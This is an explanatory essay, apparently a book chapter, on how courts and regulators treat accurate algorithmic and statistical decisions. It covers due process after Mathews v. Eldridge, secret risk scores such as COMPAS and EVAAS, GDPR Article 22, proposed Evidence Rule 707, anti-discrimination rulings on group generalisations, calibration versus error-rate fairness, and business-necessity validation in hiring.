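The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts decide how much process that requires using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when the Social Security Administration decided, from medical reports and a questionnaire, that he was no longer disabled. It stopped his payments and offered him a hearing afterwards. He argued that he should have had the hearing first.

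The Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing the stakes for people like him, how likely the existing procedure was to produce mistakes, how far a better one would reduce them, and what the extra procedure would cost the government. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the Court, judged the risk of error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

If hearings are justified by the mistakes they prevent, the case for them weakens as the first decision becomes more accurate. Suppose an agency plans to stop 10,000 people's benefits, and giving each person a hearing beforehand would prevent half of its mistakes. If its staff are wrong in 10% of cases, the hearings prevent 500 mistakes, or one for every 20 hearings. If the agency instead uses a model that is wrong in 2% of cases, they prevent 100, or one for every 100 hearings.

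In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr use the Mathews test to argue that US agencies can lawfully use machine learning in many decisions about individuals. An algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials do lowers the risk of error, which the test weighs, and it may also save money. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they add that an agency can give adequate reasons by stating what it designed an algorithm to achieve and showing that the algorithm achieves it, without disclosing every calculation.

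Danielle Citron objected to applying Mathews to computers in this way nine years before Coglianese and Lehr's first article. Her *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. Programmers translating policy into code often changed the policy, without the public notice that such a change normally requires. Citron argues that weighing the cost of a hearing against its value to one claimant misses most of the benefit, because if a single hearing exposes a faulty rule, the agency can correct it for everyone.

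In the example, the model's 200 mistakes might all come from one coding error. A hearing that uncovered it would prevent all 200, and further mistakes the next time the agency used the model. But an ordinary hearing about one person's illness might not reveal a coding error, so Citron also wants agencies to keep records of how their systems reach each decision. Her examples were mostly programs that applied written rules. A machine-learning model may contain no faulty line of code for a claimant to find. That makes her remedy harder to apply, but it doesn't weaken her objection to counting only one person's benefit from a hearing.

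In *Mathews*, Powell also warned against relying on error figures. The parties calculated reversal rates as low as 3.3% and as high as 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. He wrote that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of a procedure's fairness.

### Secret scores in Wisconsin and Houston

Eric Loomis, whose six-year sentence followed a high COMPAS score, appealed partly because the tool's owner would not disclose how it weighted his answers and his record. He argued that he therefore could not check whether the sentencing court had relied on accurate information. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the score's inputs, because he had supplied some of them himself and the rest came mostly from public records. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

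The court still limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they may not treat it as the deciding factor in a sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders as riskier than they are.

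Checking the inputs can catch errors, as when the judge in the Mercedes case found that a charge did not count as pending, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the weights. The warnings don't help much with that either, since a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how much to discount it. Loomis could hardly show that the score had made a difference when the judge denied it, though such denials can be wrong, as they were for Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

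*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) separates the question of who may exercise power over defendants from whether they use it well. A magistrate may set bail because the law gives magistrates that authority, and a passer-by doesn't acquire it by predicting better than the magistrate. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that courts using COMPAS transferred some of their influence over detention to the company that designed it, and that this new relationship needs its own justification. Notice, transparency and a chance to contest a decision concern how power is used, so they wouldn't settle whether the company should have it.

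A federal court in Texas was less willing to accept secrecy. The Houston school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher has raised pupils' test scores. Low ratings could cost teachers their jobs. SAS treated its methods as trade secrets, and neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. The district also told teachers that it could not easily correct a mistake, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the whole analysis and might change everyone else's score.

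In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' procedural claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He thought the proper remedy was to stop the district from using secret scores to end people's employment, and he did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. The parties settled that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

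Smith rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unrelated to good teaching for the district to use at all. The law requires very little of a government to defeat that kind of claim, and he thought the district had done enough. So a score can be rational enough for a government to use as a policy and still be an unlawful basis for firing someone who has no way to check it. A higher accuracy figure for EVAAS would have strengthened the district's defense against the claim Smith rejected, but teachers still couldn't have checked their scores.

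The two cases do not directly conflict, because Houston's scores could determine whether a teacher was dismissed, while the Wisconsin court allowed COMPAS only as one consideration among others. It is still odd that a teacher facing dismissal got more protection against a secret score than a man facing prison.

### The European right not to be subject to automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, however accurate the computer is, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

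Companies could avoid the rule fairly easily by having a credit agency produce a score and a bank employee formally make the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU closed much of this gap in the *SCHUFA* case (2023). A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency that would not reveal how it weighted her data. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company might have owed her an explanation, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

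In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation well enough to challenge the decision, so handing over a complicated formula would not suffice. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the applicant may see.

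This is close to Vredenburgh's reason for wanting explanations. It also allows a more modest use of LIME and similar tools, since a company can test whether a different income would have changed an applicant's result without claiming to describe everything inside the model. But an applicant who learns that she would have got the contract with another €300 a month still hasn't learned why the extra €300 should matter to the company.

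The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would state when companies may make fully automated decisions instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also allow such a decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal. It would keep the safeguards that let people obtain human intervention and contest a decision, but would make it easier for a lender to automate the original decision.

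### Proposed Rule 707

Courts also have to decide when a jury may hear an AI system's output as evidence. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. The rule covers an expert who uses AI, but it may not cover a police officer who uploads a photograph to a facial recognition program and reports the match without knowing how the program works.

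In 2025 the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, except for the output of simple instruments such as thermometers. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). According to the law firm Proskauer, one group of trial lawyers feared that the rule would cover ordinary evidence such as surveillance footage, while others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts it would require. The Justice Department thought existing rules already dealt with the problem.

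The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, presents its revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything a machine generates, and requires notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

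The draft's explanatory note directs judges to several of the premises that an accuracy figure leaves out. A judge would normally consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can access it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence. But the party offering it could overcome this problem by having an expert describe the system's training and show, perhaps with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

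The draft therefore treats an explanation mainly as evidence of reliability, and accepts good test results in its place. Grant and colleagues would think that this leaves out something the court owes the defendant. The draft's approach makes more sense for a rule about admitting evidence than for one about reaching verdicts, because the defendant can still attack the evidence in front of the jury. The committee still worried that nobody can cross-examine a machine. The note suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

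On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to seek advice from technology experts before going further, and in June its parent committee left the proposal for more study. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, an October symposium was due to consider whether the rule was needed. No version is in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

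Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead apply the hearsay rules to statements by AI. These rules generally stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them, with exceptions for statements that courts have reason to accept. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the summary of his proposal. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination. Bellin thinks the hearsay exceptions would still be a good way to sort AI evidence. He notes that no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

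## Accurate generalisations about groups that are still forbidden

In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees pay more into its pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. Everyone in the case agreed that this was true, but the US Supreme Court still held that the practice was illegal. Because the generalisation was accurate, a better explanation or a fuller hearing would not have lowered the women's contributions.

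### Using a trait and affecting a group

In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as sex or race. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, which can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm. Charging women more for a pension is disparate treatment. If an employer instead charged non-smokers more because they live longer, the same rule would apply to both sexes. But if more men than women smoked, women would pay more on average and might have a disparate impact claim. EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination.

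An employer accused of disparate impact can defend a practice as a business necessity, and evidence that the practice predicts good work may help. Accuracy is a much weaker defence to disparate treatment. In *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups in Antidiscrimination Law*, Shin (2016) finds a rule in US law against drawing inferences about people from their membership of protected groups.

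Developers of risk scores once used such generalisations openly. *Compounding Injustice*, an undergraduate thesis (Laufer, 2019), reports that as late as the 1970s, California had a score for predicting reoffending that used race as one of only four factors. Race was statistically related to the recorded outcomes, so someone judging the score only by its accuracy could have chosen to keep race in it.

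### Women's pensions

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. Using mortality tables and its own records, it set women's pension contributions 14.84% higher than men's. It argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men because they would subsidise women's pensions.

In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women contribute more than men to its pension plan because women live longer on average. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of that individual's sex. Many women die younger than the average man, and they would have taken home less pay without drawing a longer pension. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" is not a good enough reason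 to disqualify someone it doesn't fit. To the objection that men would subsidise women if contributions were equal, he replied that people with lower risks always subsidise people with higher ones in group insurance. Unmarried workers, for example, help pay for married workers' pensions. The Department itself charged men and women equally for a death benefit that was worth less to women because they live longer.

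Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, arguing that because nobody can know when a particular worker will die, using the figures for women treated each woman as individually as possible. This is a good reply to Stevens's point about individuals, because every prediction from group data is wrong about some people, and if that were enough to condemn a practice, insurers couldn't charge smokers more.

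The ruling makes more sense as a decision about which traits employers may use. Stevens noted that life expectancy also differed by race, at 72.2 years for a white baby born in 1973 and 65.9 for a nonwhite baby. He argued that a law meant to make race irrelevant at work could hardly let an employer cut white workers' take-home pay because they live longer on average. Burger answered that the exemption he relied on covered only sex.

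The court also rejected the suggestion that equal contributions would be illegal because of their disparate impact on men. Stevens wrote that even a completely neutral practice will affect some groups more than others. But the ruling let employers give retirees equal sums to spend on pensions in the open market, where insurers could still take sex into account. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Supreme Court limited this exception by holding that an employer can't offer women lower monthly benefits for the same contributions, even through outside insurers.

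### Young men and beer

Oklahoma used to let women buy weak beer (3.2% alcohol) at 18 but made men wait until 21. It defended the law as a traffic-safety measure. Police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drink-driving, 11 times the rate of 0.18% for women of the same age.

The US Constitution allows states to treat the sexes differently if doing so is substantially related to an important goal. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that traffic safety is important but called a correlation of 2% an "unduly tenuous 'fit'". Justice William Brennan, writing for the court, also doubted the figures, because police might arrest reckless young men and escort young women home. In a roadside survey of drivers under 20, 14.6% of the men and 11.5% of the women had more than a trace of alcohol in their blood. The law banned only sales, so a young man could still drink beer that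 a woman had bought.

Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought Brennan had made the wrong comparison. In his view, a claim about equality depends on how much more often young men drive drunk than young women do, not on what share of young men do it. The 2% argument would count even more strongly against banning sales to everyone aged 18 to 20, since police had arrested only about 1% of the whole age group, yet such a ban would not discriminate by sex.

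Rehnquist was right about this. The fact that 98% of young men had not been arrested is a reason to doubt that the ban was worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why basing the ban on sex was wrong. Brennan came closer to explaining it in a footnote about ethnic differences. In one national study, 25.3% of white adolescents were moderate or heavy drinkers, compared with 15.2% of Black adolescents. A state that relied only on such statistics could sell beer to Black teenagers and refuse white ones, and better data would not make that acceptable.

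### Insurance in Europe

A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different prices, but let member states keep exemptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The consumer group Test-Achats challenged Belgium's exemption for life insurance.

The Council of the EU, which had adopted the directive, argued that men and women present different risks, so treating them differently need not be discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the EU replied that the directive was based on the assumption that the two sexes were in comparable situations, and that an exemption with no time limit defeated the directive's aim. It struck down the exemption with effect from December 21, 2012. The court ruled on this narrow ground and did not hold that accurate data could never justify different prices.

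Juliane Kokott, the court's Advocate General, went further in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (2010). The governments' main examples were that women live longer and that men cause more serious accidents. Kokott replied that life expectancy also depends heavily on work, diet, smoking and other habits. Insurers were using sex as a stand-in for these because it is easier to record, and she did not think convenience could justify that.

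This argument would be weaker if sex still predicted risk after an insurer had measured everyone's habits. But Kokott also thought it would be plainly wrong for health insurers to base premiums on skin colour on the grounds that it affects the risk of skin cancer. Skin colour is more than a stand-in for habits in that case, so her objection must be to using the trait itself. She stressed that people have no influence over their sex. They have no influence over their age either, and Jorgensen would exclude both from criminal law for that reason. Kokott treated age differently because it changes over everyone's life.

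### Schauer's defence of generalising

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejects a general objection to judging people by group statistics, arguing that nobody can make decisions without generalising. Most of the dogs covered by a city's pit bull ban will never attack anyone, and an age limit for airline pilots grounds many who could still fly safely. Testing each pilot would also rely on generalisations, as does a judge's own assessment of a defendant. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he calls deciding by generalisation the insurance industry's "stock in trade".

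The philosopher Erin Beeghly also finds the complaint "you didn't treat me as an individual" insufficient, concluding in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* that no interpretation of it adequately explains why some stereotyping is wrong. If she and Schauer are right, a ruling like *Manhart* has to rest on something particular to sex, such as employers' long history of using beliefs about women to keep them out of jobs.

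Schauer thinks it can be right to ban the use of race even where it has some predictive value, partly because people tend to give it more weight than the evidence supports. That reason is harder to apply to a statistical model, which can give race the weight that best fits the data. Someone who wants to keep race out of an accurate model needs another reason, such as the insult to people whose race counts against them, or the way those people came to be at higher risk.

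### Compounding an earlier injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2024) says that past injustice can affect a prediction in two ways. It can make the data wrong, in which case more accurate data will help. It can also leave people with worse health, less money or fewer skills, and these disadvantages will count against them even if the model is perfectly accurate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* mentions Hellman's example of a woman who has suffered domestic violence. If a life insurer correctly predicts that she is more likely to die early and charges her more, it adds to the harm the abuse has already done her.

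Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and thinks people have a duty to avoid it. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), she uses this duty to explain why disparate impact sometimes wrongs people. One of her cases is a 1969 ruling against a paper mill's seniority system. The mill had once kept Black workers out of its better jobs, so they had less seniority in those jobs, and a rule that rewarded seniority prolonged the effects of the exclusion.

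Hellman distinguishes a duty to compensate victims from a limit on how others may treat them. This addresses an insurer's objection that it never hurt anyone and shouldn't have to pay for someone else's crime, because the insurer can respect the limit by spreading the cost across all its customers. A more serious difficulty is how far the duty not to compound injustice reaches. Injustice has probably contributed to many differences in wealth and health, so using nearly any credit score could compound it to some degree, and a lender would need to know when that matters enough to outweigh the risk of default.

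The duty also doesn't explain the three rulings well. Women's longer life expectancy doesn't result from a wrong done to them, and no earlier injustice made Oklahoma's young men drive drunk. The duty fits the health-cost model better, because that model predicted low spending on Black patients partly because they had received less care. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) distinguishes another objection, that accurate sorting can perpetuate patterns that undermine people's equal status in the future. This objection doesn't require tracing each applicant's disadvantage to a past wrong.

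### Who pays when institutions ignore a true risk

Banning a predictor doesn't remove the risk it predicts. Suppose a life insurer expects to pay out €600 a year for each man and €400 for each woman, and has 100 customers of each sex. If it has to charge everyone the same, it needs €500 from each, so every woman pays €100 more than her expected cost. If half the women then drop the insurance because of the price, the average cost rises to €533, and the insurer has to charge the remaining customers more.

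In *Manhart*, the Department could not point to any such exodus, probably because workers could not leave the plan without quitting their jobs. Kokott noted that higher prices for one sex would normally come with lower prices for the other, and that nobody had shown a serious danger to insurers' finances. In any case, she did not think financial reasons alone could justify discrimination.

The objection is stronger when a ban leads to physical harm. If Oklahoma's law had prevented crashes, repealing it to let young men buy beer would have put other road users at risk. A ban on considering sex can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores sex will tend to overestimate their risk. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument that COMPAS violated due process by considering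 sex, because doing so made it more accurate.

How much a ban reduces a model's accuracy depends on the model's other inputs. An insurer that records a driver's mileage, speed and past accidents may learn little more from the driver's sex. But a model can also partly infer someone's sex from their job and car, so removing sex from its inputs may end the disparate treatment while leaving much of the disparate impact.

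### Calibrated scores and unequal errors

In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The tool's owner replied that its high-risk ratings were right about equally often for both groups. Both claims can be true. In the made-up example below, each group has 1,000 defendants, every score is either 60% or 20%, and a court flags everyone who scores 60%.

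| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 60%) | 500, of whom 300 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Not flagged (score of 20%) | 500, of whom 100 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the court flags | 200 of 600, or 33% | 100 of 700, or 14% |
| Share of reoffenders whom the court misses | 100 of 400, or 25% | 150 of 300, or 50% |

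The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but among people who won't reoffend, it flags those in group A at more than twice the rate of those in group B.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

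px + (1 − p)y = p

Rearranging gives:

y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p)

If two groups have different base rates, p / (1 − p) differs too, so they can't have the same x and the same y unless the score predicts perfectly, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. In the table, x is 50% in group A and 40% in group B, and y is 33% in group A and 26% in group B.

Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no flags in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose flags are right equally often in both can't wrongly flag the same share of each group's non-reoffenders and also miss the same share of each group's reoffenders. A court could sometimes choose a threshold that equalises both error rates, but its flags would then be right more often in one group than in the other.

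These proofs don't depend on anyone's prejudice, so unequal error rates alone don't show that a developer or a court was biased. The proofs also don't show that the scores are fair, since group A's higher base rate may partly reflect how it is policed. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because correcting for a biased target can make a model more accurate about what matters. But when the base rates really differ, a better target won't remove the conflict the proofs describe.

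The court could equalise one error rate by treating the groups differently. It could hold a lottery to spare 286 of the 500 people in group A who score 60%, so that it wrongly flags only 14% of the group's non-reoffenders. About 171 of those spared would reoffend. The court would still flag everyone in group B with the same score, which would be disparate treatment.

### Hedden's challenge

Error rates can also become equal without helping anyone. Suppose police arrest another 1,000 people from group A, who all score 20%. The court still wrongly flags the same 200 people, but they are now 200 of 1,400 non-reoffenders, or 14%. It now misses 300 of 600 reoffenders, or 50%. Both error rates now match group B's, but the 200 people wrongly flagged are no better off.

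In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias and are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor gives each person the exact chance that their coin will land heads, which seems perfectly fair to everyone. Suppose the north room has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, while the south room has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. About half the coins in each room will land heads. If the predictor says "heads" whenever the chance is above 50%, it will on average wrongly predict heads for 10% of the coins that land tails in the north room and 40% of those that land tails in the south room.

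Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require equal error rates. His example rules out all the statistical criteria he considers, except calibration within each group, as requirements of fairness. But calibration isn't enough for fairness. A court could give everyone in group A a score of 40%, which would be calibrated, and then flag anyone above 35%. It would flag all 1,000 people, including 500 who would score 20% under a more careful assessment.

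Defendants differ from Hedden's coins in important ways. If Dawid is right, a defendant has no exact chance of reoffending for a model to find. The court's records may also be less informative about one group than another, and race is not randomly assigned. Unequal error rates can be a sign of poor data or biased policing, so they are worth investigating even if they are not unfair in themselves.

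Hedden's argument is about predictions, and a court that acts on fair predictions can still distribute burdens unfairly. Bolinger's complaint about the prison yard applies here, since innocent people in group A are more likely to be flagged only because others in their group reoffend more often. How much this matters depends on what the court does with the people it flags. If it jails them, 200 people in group A lose their liberty for crimes they would not have committed, but if it texts them about their next hearing, the same error rate does them almost no harm.

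## Business necessity: when validity is a legal defence

An employer whose hiring test has a disparate impact can defend it as a business necessity by showing that it is job-related and consistent with the needs of the business. Employers usually support this defence with validation, which means using data or job analysis to show that a test measures or predicts what they use it for.

In hiring, therefore, something like the argument from accuracy has legal force. Judges and officials have disagreed for more than 50 years about how good the evidence has to be, and in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that employers need very little evidence.

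### From *Griggs* to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Until 1965, the Duke Power Company let Black employees at one of its North Carolina power stations work only in the labour department, where the highest wage was lower than the lowest wage in the departments that employed white workers. On the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began requiring new employees outside the labour department to pass two aptitude tests in addition to having a high school diploma. In 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Yet white employees who had not met these requirements were still performing well in the better-paid departments.

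In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company because it had not shown that either requirement was related to the jobs. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that good intentions don't excuse practices that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups. He added that tests must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". An employer could therefore break the law by using a test that measured intelligence accurately but was unrelated to the job.

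A paper mill later tried to defend its tests with data. Shortly before trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a study. Supervisors picked the better employee from each of a series of pairs, and the psychologist checked whether those they preferred had higher test scores. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected the study. Applicants had to pass two tests, but both tests predicted the supervisors' ratings in only two of ten job groups, and nobody knew what standard the supervisors had applied. The study also covered mostly experienced white workers in senior jobs, while the mill gave the tests to young applicants for junior jobs, many of whom were not white. The court objected to the study's target and population, as Coston and colleagues would with a predictive model.

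The Supreme Court made the defence easier in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries. Workers now had to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. The employer then only had to produce evidence that the practice served its legitimate goals "in a significant way", and the workers had to persuade the court that it didn't. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which makes the employer prove its defence. A case now has three steps:

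1. The applicants prove that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

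The Act doesn't define the phrase in the second step. Its statement of purposes refers to the concepts of business necessity and job-relatedness in *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*, but those decisions described the standard in several ways, some stricter than others.

The law also lets applicants challenge a decision process as a whole if its parts can't be separated for analysis, which helps them when a model combines hundreds of inputs. An employer can't use business necessity to defend disparate treatment, however valid its model is.

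### Three kinds of validation

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines treat a test with a disparate impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, and they recognise three ways to validate a test.

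Criterion-related validity requires data showing that scores predict important parts of job performance. A call centre might test 300 applicants, hire them without looking at the scores, and a year later compare the scores with how well those people handle calls. Content validity requires the test to be a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for typists. Construct validity requires the employer to show that the test measures some characteristic, such as patience, and that the characteristic matters for success in the job.

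The accuracy figures that developers report for hiring models most resemble evidence of criterion-related validity, but only if the model predicts job performance. A model that predicts which applicants recruiters will interview could be 95% accurate and provide no evidence that those applicants are good at the job. Developers can't always rely on content validity instead, because the Guidelines don't accept it for traits that an employer has to infer, such as intelligence or personality. A program that rates applicants' enthusiasm from a video would need one of the other kinds of evidence.

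The Guidelines generally require the link between scores and performance to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a link that strong less than 5% of the time. A software company with records of 10,000 workers can meet this standard with a correlation of about 0.02, which is useless for choosing between two applicants, while an employer with 50 workers needs a much stronger one. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they call for close review when an employer relies on a weak correlation from a large sample and the test has a large adverse impact.

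### A test that fails the four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 100 jobs at a warehouse. The warehouse gives everyone a test and hires the 100 highest scorers, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. Under a rule of thumb in the Guidelines, a disparate impact generally exists if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Group B's rate is two-thirds of group A's (40% divided by 60%), so the warehouse has to justify the test.

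Suppose the test's correlation with later job performance is 0.3. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in performance that the test explains, which is 9%. If scores and performance both follow bell curves and the warehouse hires the top half, the share of its hires who are better than the median applicant is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For r = 0.3, this comes to about 60%.

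| Correlation | Variance explained | Above-median workers among 100 hires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 0% | 50 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67 |
| 1 (a perfect test) | 100% | 100 |

The warehouse can fairly argue that the 9% figure understates the test's value. The gain in average performance is proportional to the correlation, so this test achieves 30% of the gain a perfect test would. Ten more good workers in every hundred could be worth a lot to a company that hires thousands a year.

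The rejected applicants can reply that 40 of them would also have been above-median workers, and that a warehouse could operate without the test. They can also point out that most of the difference in hiring comes from the test's weakness. Suppose the test is fair in the sense that people with the same score perform equally well on average, whichever group they come from. The gap in scores is then about half a standard deviation, but the gap in performance is only about 0.15 standard deviations. If the warehouse could hire by actual performance, it would take about 53 people from group A and 47 from group B, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The test doesn't account for 91% of the variation in performance, and the groups hardly differ in that part.

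The selective labels problem can also lead an employer to underestimate its test's validity. In this example, the correlation among the 100 people hired would be only about 0.19, because they all have fairly high scores. Statisticians can correct for this, but they have to assume the test works the same way for the people the warehouse rejected.

This test is useful, but "necessity" is too strong a word for it. The same modest improvement would matter much more in hiring guards for a nuclear plant than in hiring people to stack boxes.

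### How much predictive power is enough?

Two cases about SEPTA, the public transport authority for the Philadelphia area, show how courts have tried to set a standard. In the 1990s SEPTA required applicants for its transit police to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. On average, almost 60% of men and 12% of women passed. SEPTA had evidence that fitter officers made more arrests, but many of its serving officers had failed its fitness tests and kept their jobs.

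In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), the Third Circuit federal appeals court rejected the argument that more fitness is always better. It held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. A correlation alone can't establish that minimum, because if faster runners are better officers, it supports an 11-minute limit as much as a 12-minute one.

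SEPTA won when the case returned to the court in 2002. It had evidence that 70% to 90% of people who passed the run could do a set of physical tasks the job required, compared with 5% to 20% of those who failed. In the warehouse example, the equivalent figures are 60% and 40%. The court also noted that nearly all the women who trained for the run could pass it.

*El v. SEPTA* (2007) concerned a rule against hiring people with violent convictions to drive disabled passengers. Douglas El, a 55-year-old Black man, lost his job because of a murder conviction from when he was 15. The Third Circuit recognised that hiring always involves some risk and held that a policy like SEPTA's must "accurately distinguish" between applicants who pose an unacceptable risk and those who don't.

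That is a demanding standard, but SEPTA met it with fairly weak evidence. Its expert reported that people with old violent convictions are less likely to reoffend than people with recent ones, but still somewhat more likely than people with no conviction. This shows only that El's risk was higher than average, which could still be low. The court had doubts about the policy and suggested that El might have reached a jury with an expert of his own, but he hadn't hired one, so SEPTA won without a trial.

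Although SEPTA eventually won both cases, they support asking for stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation. They also show that the result can depend on whether an applicant can afford to challenge the employer's statistics.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

A test that easily meets the standard in *Lanning* can still fail at the third step. Suppose the warehouse's software developer finds another model that also has a correlation of 0.3 with performance but selects 55 people from group A and 45 from group B, so that group B's selection rate is 82% of group A's. If the second model costs no more to use, the first model's validity does not justify keeping its larger disparity.

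Such alternatives are probably common, because similarly accurate models often make different predictions for many people. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues therefore argue that companies that build or use models in hiring, housing and lending should have a duty to search for less discriminatory ones before deploying any. Developers already try many versions of a model to improve its accuracy, so comparing their disparities as well can take little extra work. Under the usual reading of the third step, applicants have to find the alternative. Their expert could once suggest a different published test, but finding an alternative model requires the applicants' data, which the employer or its software supplier holds.

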